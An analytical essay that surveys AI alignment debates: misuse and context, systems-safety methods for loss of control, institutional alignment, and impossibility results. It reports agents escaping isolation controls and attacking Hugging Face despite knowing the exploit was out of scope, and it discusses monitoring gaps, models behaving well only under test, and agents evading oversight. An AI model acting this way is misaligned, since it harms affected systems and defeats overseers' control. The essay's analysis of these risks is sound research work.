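The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more precise argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose someone asks a language model to write a friendly email reminding an employee about a project deadline and asking her to open a link. The request could come from a manager or from a criminal whose link leads to a fake login page. The email is the same in both cases, because the malicious part is on the web page, which the model never sees.

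If a criminal's request and a manager's request look identical to the model, it has to treat them alike, so it can stop 90% of the fraud only by refusing 90% of the honest work. Training the model to put more weight on preventing fraud doesn't help, because it still lacks the information to tell the requests apart. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where the attack arrives, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They also point out that a company can recover some of the missing context by reviewing an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests.

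They admit exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. The essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject agreed. Many developers block all nudes anyway, because that inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. Building refusals into a model can therefore make sense even when the model lacks context, provided that wrongly refusing people does little harm.

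Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding where to intervene takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than their title suggests, since they say that aligning models is useful and that their argument applies mainly to misuse. Their argument is weaker for today's agents than for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has all the information it needs to recognise the fraud. A careful criminal can still divide the job among several accounts, but that takes more effort.

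### From email filters to resilience

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, now with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation, STABL, and a broader version of their position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people's views of AI by whether they take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and defend existing professions and rules as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think that too few others do.

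Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease and the other replies that clinical trials take years. They agree that trials take years but ask whether they could be faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They expect institutions to set the pace of change, but also think those institutions need serious reform.

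Alignment is only one of the defences Kapoor and colleagues propose. They want resilience to become central, and call it the most neglected part. RAND (2026) also wants policymakers to make resilience their main goal, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they need defences that still work when an attacker uses an unaligned model. The email scanner is a small example of such a defence.

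The obstacles don't slow everyone equally, which weakens the argument. A hospital needs approval, training and new routines before it can use AI well, while a criminal with a stolen password needs none of these. Harm could therefore spread faster than the reforms meant to contain it. Resilience also requires that enough of society survives a shock to recover, so it offers little protection against the irreversible catastrophes that worry Christiano and MIRI.

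### Parts that plan

A more serious objection to the whole tradition is that a capable AI might look for the moment when its monitors are weakest, whereas a faulty angle sensor fails regardless of how tired the crew is. Korzekwa (2023) made an early version of this objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, arguing that many proposed rules failed to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. Suppose a gap in the controls lets through one harmful action in a thousand. An agent that can try a thousand times gets through at least once with probability $1-(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or about 63%, if it chooses at random, and the probability is higher if it learns from its failures.

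People who apply these methods to AI acknowledge the limit. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, say that their framework doesn't address alignment and that its use for superintelligence is an open question. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA together with FRAM, a method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. They note that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate FRAM's assumption that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. Such agents already exist. OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents circumvented the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them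 to target.

One could reply that the objection assumes the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor opposed treating AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. That reply is harder to rely on now, though an agent can get around a badly designed control without being superintelligent.

Defenders could also answer that the tradition has always studied system parts that can plan, since people are among them. The House committee described a plan at Boeing to downplay MCAS, so at least one part of that system was working against the controls on it. That is fair, but pilots want to land safely and company managers have reason to fear the courts. An AI may have neither motive, and it can act much faster than a pilot or a manager.

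A better reply is that STPA doesn't depend on motives. Analysts specify states the system must never enter, such as an AI having more ability than its safeguards can handle, and then look for possible causes. These can include an agent trying to bring about such a state. Barrett and colleagues say the method works equally well for security, where attackers are the normal case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied it to a published plan for controlling an AI and found causes that less structured analysis may miss.

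Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The public documents they used name someone who can expand the agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Staff who can shut the agent down may do so too late, because the decision has to pass through several people. The monitoring system reviews a session after it has ended, so its warning may arrive when the agent's code is already in use. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

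All of these problems can arise without a scheming AI, though one could exploit them all. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public material and did not confirm that any company has these gaps. Someone inside a company may well have the authority that its published documents leave out.

Much of the method therefore survives the objection, including the search for dangerous states, the map of who can stop what, and the attention to delay. But analysts can't assume that everyone acts in good faith, or use past failure rates to predict what an opponent that learns will do. Dobbe's requirement that a controller be able to observe what it controls also becomes much harder to meet. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a company can have clear lines of authority and quick shutdown procedures and still act on false information. STPA can identify which safeguards depend on the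 model's honesty, but finding out whether the model is honest requires technical work on the model.

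## The case for aligning AI and institutions together

Boeing, its regulator and its passengers all agreed that aircraft should not crash, so investigators could start by looking for causes. People have no such agreement about what a video app or a school is for, and the organisation that runs it may want something its users don't. Some researchers therefore argue that AI systems and the institutions that use them must be aligned with people's values at the same time. Their argument began with the economics of contracts.

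### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward used to train an AI system to a contract with a human worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting terms for unlikely events costs too much, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check.

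Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, so better engineering alone won't remove them. Closing some gaps can make others worse. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A flat salary may work better.

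"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes as its main example a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and now finds a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she would expect to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Courts and customs supply such unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms.

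Writing the missing norms into the robot would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The boxes may hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the patients may consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it will harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to predict, as the mover can, what the community around it would condemn, and to count that against an action. This differs from learning one person's preferences because norms belong to a group.

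Language models have made it much easier to predict disapproval since 2018, though a model that can predict it may still not act on the prediction. The argument also treats the surrounding institutions as fixed. An AI that reads local norms accurately will learn to break vases in a firm where everyone tolerates breakages to meet a deadline.

### Borrowing from society

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, applied the contract idea to language models. Here the contract is the model that scores answers in training from human feedback. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

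$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Suppose three people in four prefer the longer of two answers. The formula then scores the longer answer $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher, whether those people found it more accurate or were just impressed by its length. A model trained on such scores may learn to give needlessly long answers.

Stanczak and colleagues suggest three sources of help with the gaps, including social norms and law. An assistant that followed social norms would not recommend an evening in a bar where alcohol is forbidden. Law offers outside controls, such as standard documentation, and methods that developers can imitate inside the model, such as having it criticise its own answers against written principles.

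Economics offers ways to combine the interests of different groups. Suppose one version of a model scores 90 out of 100 for usefulness to 95% of users and 40 for the other 5%, while a second version scores 88 and 70. The first version has a slightly higher average score (87.5 against 87.1). Switching to the second is not a Pareto improvement (a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody), because the majority loses two points. But a developer who maximises the score of the worst-off group, or the product of the two groups' scores, will choose the second. Stanczak and colleagues favour welfare measures of this kind because strict Pareto efficiency can preserve an unfair starting point.

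Most of these proposals change the model and treat institutions as a source of ideas. But towards the end, Stanczak and colleagues ask who writes the contract. They see its gaps as a democratic opportunity, because the people a model affects could keep revising what it should aim for. They say little about why a company would give up that control.

### From connection to quarterly revenue

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, treat institutions as also needing alignment. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments. They worry that "sociotechnical alignment" could become too vague to guide design decisions. They want AI systems and institutions to serve what people value, without anyone imposing a single idea of the good life.

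In the main example, a user of a social media app wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system can't measure connection, so it records engagement, such as time spent scrolling. The company summarizes engagement as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Someone who scrolls alone until two in the morning may well bring in more revenue than someone who uses the app for five minutes to arrange dinner with an old friend.

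The losses compound quickly. If each of the three later measures has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors at each step are independent, revenue has a correlation of only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ with connection, even before anyone tries to maximise revenue. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how every level can have a fairly good measure of the level below while the top has a poor measure of what users wanted.

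Edelman and colleagues give three causes for failures of this kind. Incentives at one level distort values at another, as in the app. People also struggle to discover or express shared goals. For example, political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, so voters argue about how to raise scores and never get to make creative or well-rounded citizens the goal. Finally, democratic correction takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

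### Why not preferences or plain text?

They argue that these failures persist partly because of how people represent values. Economists and AI developers have mostly used preferences, which rank outcomes from better to worse without recording the reasons. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, such as those made under addiction or without full information. But deciding which choices are distorted requires a judgement about what is good for people, and that judgement can't come from the ranking.

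Rankings also make disagreements look like differences in taste. One group may put free speech above removing harmful posts because open debate helps people find the truth, while another puts safety and dignity first. The groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps change their minds, but a system that stores only the two rankings loses the reasons. Rankings don't easily capture acts with a social meaning either. People applaud because that is how an audience shows appreciation, and a theory that explains clapping by each person's private benefit leaves out that meaning.

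AI companies now often state values in plain-language behaviour specifications, which Edelman and colleagues consider too loose. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, because giving them helps her pass, refusing helps her learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Public consultations produce principles such as "The AI should be fun", and slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a side.

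People who rate AI answers face the same vagueness. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges, because choosing the better answer means putting some principles ahead of others. If nobody examines how they use this discretion, the process could become a "kangaroo court", with arbitrary judgements and no accountability.

But the comparison with judges also suggests a remedy that is simpler than a new theory of values, though still an institutional reform. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism of plain text because law comes with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles. These features belong to courts and the legal profession at least as much as to the wording of statutes. A developer could keep its vague principles and set up a body that rules on hard cases and publishes its reasons.

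### What a richer model contains

Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a better model of values. It should separate values from cravings, fads and the effects of manipulation. It should represent shared norms and collective goods as well as what individuals want. It should also carry over to new situations, which requires keeping the reasons behind a value. They call such models "thick", anthropologists' word for descriptions that include what an act means to the people involved. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say.

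Their most detailed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl thinking about having an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. The method defines these criteria as values unless people use them only as a means to something else. Some participants at first preferred a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they paid attention to whether the girl would be able to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

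Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph of values, with each arrow pointing to the wiser of two values. An algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that the group considers wisest. Unlike in an ordinary vote, a value that few people started with can win if many others come to see it as wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

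That figure is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but the participants had little at stake, and Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. The interviewing model may have suggested answers that people then accepted, a danger Edelman and colleagues see in plain text. The values in the graph are still sentences, and the only extra structure is their common format and the arrows between them. The method ends with identifying the winning values. Somebody else must train a model to follow them, and no institution has to change.

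### Five proposed uses

Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations, so their five areas of application are mainly plans for research. The first three concern AI agents. A personal assistant could help users work out what they care about. Someone who asks about healthy living may want energy and joy in exercise more than better test results. An AI moderator could learn a community's norms well enough not to ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Agents that negotiate for companies or countries could commit to values, which cover situations that no contract lists. This could keep them from escalating a trade dispute into threats of cyberattacks, but nobody yet knows how to stop an agent from faking such a commitment.

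The plan for the economy is more ambitious. An AI intermediary would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay companies for how much they improved their customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym, for example, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of their subscriptions.

This proposal addresses incentives, which a better description of values cannot fix by itself. The social media company may know that scrolling isn't connection and still prefer the revenue. But paying for measured well-being brings back the problem of the teacher and the test scores, since companies will improve whatever the intermediary can measure and neglect the rest. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an open question. The intermediary would also be an institution with its own interests, so somebody would have to align it.

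For government, Edelman and colleagues propose AI representatives that can negotiate on citizens' behalf as fast as companies' AI systems act. They imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a construction project before the many people it would displace can respond. A legislature could prevent that more simply by making permits take longer, though Edelman and colleagues think countries that keep to human decision-making speeds may struggle to compete. They also criticise systems that use citizens' past preferences to guess what they would approve, because such systems lack accountability. An AI representative that extrapolates from citizens' past values has much the same weakness, although citizens could at least inspect the reasons it gives.

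The case for aligning AI and institutions together is fairly strong if it claims only that each limits what the other can achieve. If engineers build an app that protects users' time but the company still earns more the longer people use it, the company has a reason to retrain the app. If the company reforms but can't steer its AI, the reform achieves little, as Grietzer pointed out. Both may not have to change at once, since a new way of paying for apps could arrive years before an app that understands connection. Even with a thick model of values, engineers would still have to get those values into a neural network, which MIRI considers the more fundamental difficulty.

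### Do these models leave out the institutions?

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, object that alignment research keeps reducing social life to individuals. They give as an example Stanczak and colleagues, whose paper treats the relation between AI and institutions as one between a principal and an agent. Sarkar and Faik instead use the concept of an "institutional logic" from organisational studies, which means the assumptions from which people in a market, a profession, a state or a family learn what counts as a reasonable decision. For example, a professional may justify a decision by expertise and a manager by the firm's market position. People's values therefore form partly inside institutions, and adding up individual answers can't show how.

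They illustrate this with an imaginary public university that hires a company to provide an AI tutor. The company chooses the training data, safety principles and tests, while the university can adjust little more than instructions and access. Official statements describe the tutor as a complement to human tutors, but internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour. An analyst who considers only principals and agents would ask whether the tutor does what the university wants. Sarkar and Faik ask why the university wants it, and answer that it faces pressure to compete with other universities. They also identify two harms that the university's oversight committee does nothing to reduce: the threat to graduate tutors' jobs and the use of their past work as training data.

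The framework still leaves much to the analyst's judgment. Sarkar and Faik distinguish a "hybrid" logic, in which a second set of standards guides decisions, from a "hijacked" one, in which an organisation only borrows the language of those standards. They classify the university as a hybrid of professional and market logic, partly because it has a long contract with the company. But a long contract shows only that the commercial arrangement will last, whether or not professional standards do. Another analyst could read the internal plans and call the same case hijacked.

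The criticism of Stanczak and colleagues is partly right, and they accept some of it, warning that the contract metaphor can obscure wider political forces. But an analysis in terms of principals and agents can still take institutions into account. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the same economic theory and concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance.

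Sarkar and Faik's objection applies to the moral graph, because the method combines answers from individual interviews. Parents who have spent years in a school system that overemphasizes test scores may sincerely value high scores, and the interview offers no obvious way to tell whether the system produced that value. Sarkar and Faik don't direct their objection at *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Sarkar co-wrote and which also criticizes reducing shared norms to private benefits.

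### Who decides that an institution is misaligned?

Calling an institution misaligned means comparing it with what people value, so whoever defines "value" partly decides which institutions count as misaligned. In the abortion example, participants who began with the Bible's authority also ended up with considerations such as the girl's "personal relationship with faith and conscience". Edelman and colleagues see this as getting past ideology to the underlying value. A believer who thinks scripture is binding even when it conflicts with her conscience could reply that the interview replaced her value with a more liberal one.

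*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes aligning AI with whatever principles come out of a fair process, as a way to avoid settling such questions in advance. Gabriel, who also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, and Keeling argue that aligning AI with human intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They argue that these targets also fail to justify the system to the people it affects, who may hold very different beliefs about what is valuable.

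This develops Gabriel's earlier account of fair principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Keeling and many others, similarly proposes using fair public deliberation to find principles for settling the competing claims of users, developers and society. The approach can also extend to institutions. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI systems used in society's central institutions must be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst-off.

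A fair process is attractive because people who will never agree about abortion can still accept the result of the same election. But they have to agree on what makes a process fair. Suppose the imaginary university lets 5,000 students and 50 graduate tutors vote on the AI tutor. If each person gets one vote, the students' convenience will easily outweigh the tutors' jobs. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an AI & Humanity Lab abstract for a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The tutors' claims would then count for more, but somebody would have to judge how much a lost job weighs against quicker help with homework, and that is the kind of moral question the process was supposed to settle.

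Some of the disagreement is about more than voting rules. Daniel Bashir observes that Gabriel's framework starts from liberal-democratic categories, which feel natural in some societies but may not be shared by other traditions. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the research group MINT argue that crowdsourcing, training from human feedback and training on written principles all fail to make an AI's answers to contested moral questions politically legitimate. If they are right, none of the main methods used today is yet the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling have in mind.

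Appealing to a fair process therefore shifts the dispute to which process is fair, without ending it. That can still help, because people often accept a procedure before they know who will win. The 89% approval of the moral graph is modest evidence that they can do so even on abortion.

LaCroix grants that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who has authority, but he thinks some problems would remain even if everyone agreed on the procedure. Developers could still choose a poor measure of the agreed goal, and the public might be unable to check what the system does. He also doubts that any real process can be fully legitimate, because some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. A powerful institution may also be able to ignore the result. If a fair process concluded that a social media company should stop maximising engagement, the company could keep its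 own priorities anyway, as the national coal board did.

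## The case that alignment can be neither finished nor sufficient

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that a target for AI wouldn't make it safe, even if a fair process produced the target and companies respected it. He claims that human values don't supply a well-defined target, and that where people do define one, nobody can guarantee that an AI will meet it in every situation. He adds that an AI that did meet it could still help to damage society.

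Großmann argues each later claim by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the earlier one fails, so a reader can reject the first and still accept the third. His position is also less radical than his title suggests. He grants that engineers can meet narrow targets under restricted conditions, and he calls alignment an important form of risk control, but he rejects the idea that someone could solve it once and for all.

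### Judging by results

People sometimes call an AI misaligned because it caused harm. Großmann objects that this makes the claim untestable. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so after an accident a developer can always say she never intended the harm, and "misaligned" then means little more than "something went wrong".

Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, it would have done exactly what its developers wanted. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, anyone who judges by consequences would have to call that AI misaligned, and would have to choose whether to judge it in 2010, 2030 or 2100. In negligence cases, courts avoid this problem by considering what a person could have known when they acted. Großmann wants to apply the same rule to alignment, by fixing the target first and then comparing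 the AI's behaviour with it.

That seems right, but it leaves open Gabriel's question of which target to choose. People's views also change, partly because of AI itself. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias takes moral judgement. Researchers who edited the word associations in a language system removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to decide which link was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

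Großmann's legal comparison also counts against his argument. People disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and the standard changes over the decades, yet courts decide negligence cases every day. An alignment target can likewise be contested and still be clear enough to apply. He quotes one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and carried on. People can call that behavior misaligned without a theory of human values.

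His other main example is an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, after which a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. This case is easy under the rule he takes from negligence law, because nobody could have foreseen the pathogen. The first claim is therefore a good argument against using "aligned with human values" as a pass-or-fail test for a model, but a much weaker one against using "aligned with this written specification".

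### What the impossibility proofs rule out

The second claim rests partly on mathematics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues use this result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) to show that no program can check every possible AI for alignment.

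The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists. For any program $M$, we can build an assistant that runs $M$ silently, then sends a fraudulent email if $M$ ever stops. The assistant is harmless exactly when $M$ runs forever, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether $M$ stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) had already used the theory of computation to argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible.

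Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about an *arbitrary* AI. No single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and engineers can choose to build only what they can check. If a system always stops and its input has $L$ bits, a checker can in principle try all $2^L$ inputs. This is hopeless in practice, since a message of just 38 characters, at 8 bits each, allows about $3 \times 10^{91}$ possibilities, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, in which a second program tests every output and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The combined system's outputs always pass the test, but somebody has to write the test, which brings back the problem of the target.

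Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a certificate for one version of a system doesn't carry over when the system rewrites itself, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will stay safe. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can verify a fixed system at a fixed moment. A developer could therefore check each version before running it and reject any change that can't be checked, though this would make the system slower to improve and less flexible.

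Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because their memory and precision are limited. The obstacle for these models is time. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly for every such network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Agarwal concludes that a check covering an unlimited range of inputs can't be sound (never passing a misaligned system), complete (never failing an aligned one) and fast all at once, though any two are possible.

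Agarwal illustrates the problem with a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers correctly only above some threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between them, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. After $n$ tests there is always an untested gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide, and the cutoff between aligned and misaligned might fall inside it.

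But a tester who knows that the line is at 0.05 can tell the two systems apart with one test at 0.05. The proof depends on the line falling somewhere the tester didn't look. Real models are much harder to test, because there are vastly more places to look and nobody knows where most of the lines are. Still, the worst-case result shows only that every fast testing method gets some system wrong, which may not be the system being tested.

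Agarwal also tried a sound, fast method on a tiny network with 32 hidden units. It certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to behave safely, and was inconclusive at 64% or above. The network had scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so the method may sometimes have been correct not to certify it.

Großmann accepts that the complexity results describe worst cases, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover them. That is true, but a developer can learn a good deal without such a guarantee. If testers draw $n$ independent cases from the situations in which a model will be used and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. For three million tests without a failure, that bound is about one in a million.

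This reasoning also has weak points, because it requires test cases to resemble real use, testers to recognise failures, and the model to behave the same way outside tests. Großmann adds, much as Krueger did, that wide use can turn a low failure rate into many failures.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that a low average failure rate is little comfort, because a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare case that suits it. Safety engineers face the same objection. Yao also calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one failure in a billion, would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days. This assumes every failure is catastrophic, which is hard to believe. The point about searching is stronger, and it is a good reason to find out whether a model has such goals. But the complexity results don't show that people can't find this out about a given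 model.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that limited samples from a large range of situations will leave rare, costly ones under-tested, and concludes that overseers should concentrate on situations where safety is at stake instead of covering everything evenly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. On this approach, the few cases a system fails are more informative than a high overall score.

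### Harm without a misaligned machine

Großmann's third claim doesn't rely on theorems. Many institutions depend on the fact that writing to them takes effort. Suppose a council receives 300 comments on a building plan and an official reads 20 an hour, which takes 15 hours. If AI assistants make commenting effortless and 30,000 comments arrive, reading them takes 1,500 hours, most of a working year. Every assistant has done what its user legitimately asked, so retraining the assistants wouldn't help unless it made them refuse to help people write to their council. The council has to change, perhaps by checking that commenters live nearby or by using software to group similar objections.

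Großmann also imagines a small hacking group that would normally give up on an unfamiliar computer system. An aligned AI explains how the system is built and what its logs mean. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. This example is weaker because the developer can review the account's history, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. Großmann further argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group.

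The third claim is convincing, but it relies on the kind of definition that the first claim calls into question. If "aligned" meant "has no harmful consequences", an aligned AI could not harm society. The third claim makes sense only if alignment means meeting a stated target, and people who define it that way, such as Christiano, already accept that an aligned AI can do harm.

Defenders of alignment might answer that it is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann replies that people can't identify all catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can have large effects. That is no doubt true, but a known danger is no less urgent because there may be others.

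### Following the norms of each setting

Großmann takes moral disagreement as a sign that alignment lacks a target. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, think AI can do without moral agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they want AI to behave appropriately, which means following the norms that a particular community upholds through approval and disapproval. An assistant for comedy writers can risk an offensive joke that a technical support assistant can't. They argue that societies have always worked despite "substantial internal misalignment", because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep disagreements from escalating.

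Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up with the same ethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" depends on a similar assumption. Leibo and colleagues prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a patchwork quilt, in which what matters is stitching the pieces together, even though they never come to match.

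They want AI systems to get more information about where they are and whom they are talking to, and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would adapt systems to their own norms, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. The company that builds the underlying model would still keep basic safety limits in place.

This is a realistic account of how people who disagree manage to share a city. It also fits language models better than older theories did. In 2016 researchers worried about how to tell a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already make that distinction.

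But Grietzer's point about values applies to norms too, since a model can know a norm and not follow it. The agent in the Hugging Face attack knew the exploit was out of bounds, and one of its reasons for continuing was "peers doing it". If the other agents count as its community, it was arguably following that community's norm.

Leibo and colleagues admit that "appropriate" doesn't mean "good", since slave societies considered slavery appropriate. They answer the charge of relativism by saying that people can rigorously study how societies manage conflict, even though norms vary. Such study can explain how a society stays stable, but a slave society can be stable too. The basic safety limits are supposed to prevent the worst cases, and somebody has to choose those limits for everyone, including people who disagree with them.

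Their treatment of power has a similar gap. They expect both people and AI systems to seek power, and think the real danger is that one person, AI system or coalition gains so much that nobody can restrain it. They would therefore put more effort into institutions that keep power divided and less into perfecting any single AI's motives. This works only as long as those institutions are strong enough to punish the AI.

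Großmann and Leibo's group agree that no single set of human values can serve as the target and that the work of alignment never ends. Großmann sees disagreement over values as a defect in the concept of alignment, while Leibo and colleagues see it as the normal condition of society and hold that each setting supplies its own standard. Großmann's later claims still apply to their proposal, because nobody can guarantee that a model will follow the norms of ten thousand different settings, and each of the 30,000 comments to the council may be perfectly appropriate on its own.

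### Improvement without guarantees

People who think alignment is solvable seldom promise a proof. Leike wrote in January 2026 that it increasingly looks solvable, but Transformer reports that he also said "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved", and that people have to keep doing the work. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a forum essay, compares alignment to marriage and parenting, which people maintain and never solve. One commenter replied that a system able to do the maintaining would count as a solution. That is close to how people normally use the word, as when they say that London solved its cholera problem with sewers, which still need repairs.

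Medicine and aviation operate without guarantees of safety. A drug trial can't show that a medicine is safe for every patient, and nobody has proved that a given airliner will never crash. Regulators accept evidence that the risk is low enough, and in both fields they can count deaths to see whether safety is improving. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak sees a comparable trend in AI and lists compliance with written specifications among the measures on which more capable models do better.

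Yao answers that aviation became as safe as it is through a century of learning from fatal crashes, and that nobody can learn from an existential failure. This is the best objection to the comparison. But the aviation industry also learns from faults that kill no one, and AI developers can do the same if small failures resemble large ones. It is uncertain whether small AI failures do, and complexity theorems don't settle the question.

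Alignment could also be insufficient and still be necessary and the most urgent task. Großmann says that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, which many alignment researchers would accept. The practical dispute is about where additional money should go, and he doesn't compare what it would achieve in technical research with what it would achieve in public institutions. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate is at least relevant to that dispute, because it treats safety as something that more money can improve. According to Transformer, he thinks that significant investment in safety work, together with the political will for international coordination, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. This is one person's guess, and it depends on politics as well as engineering.

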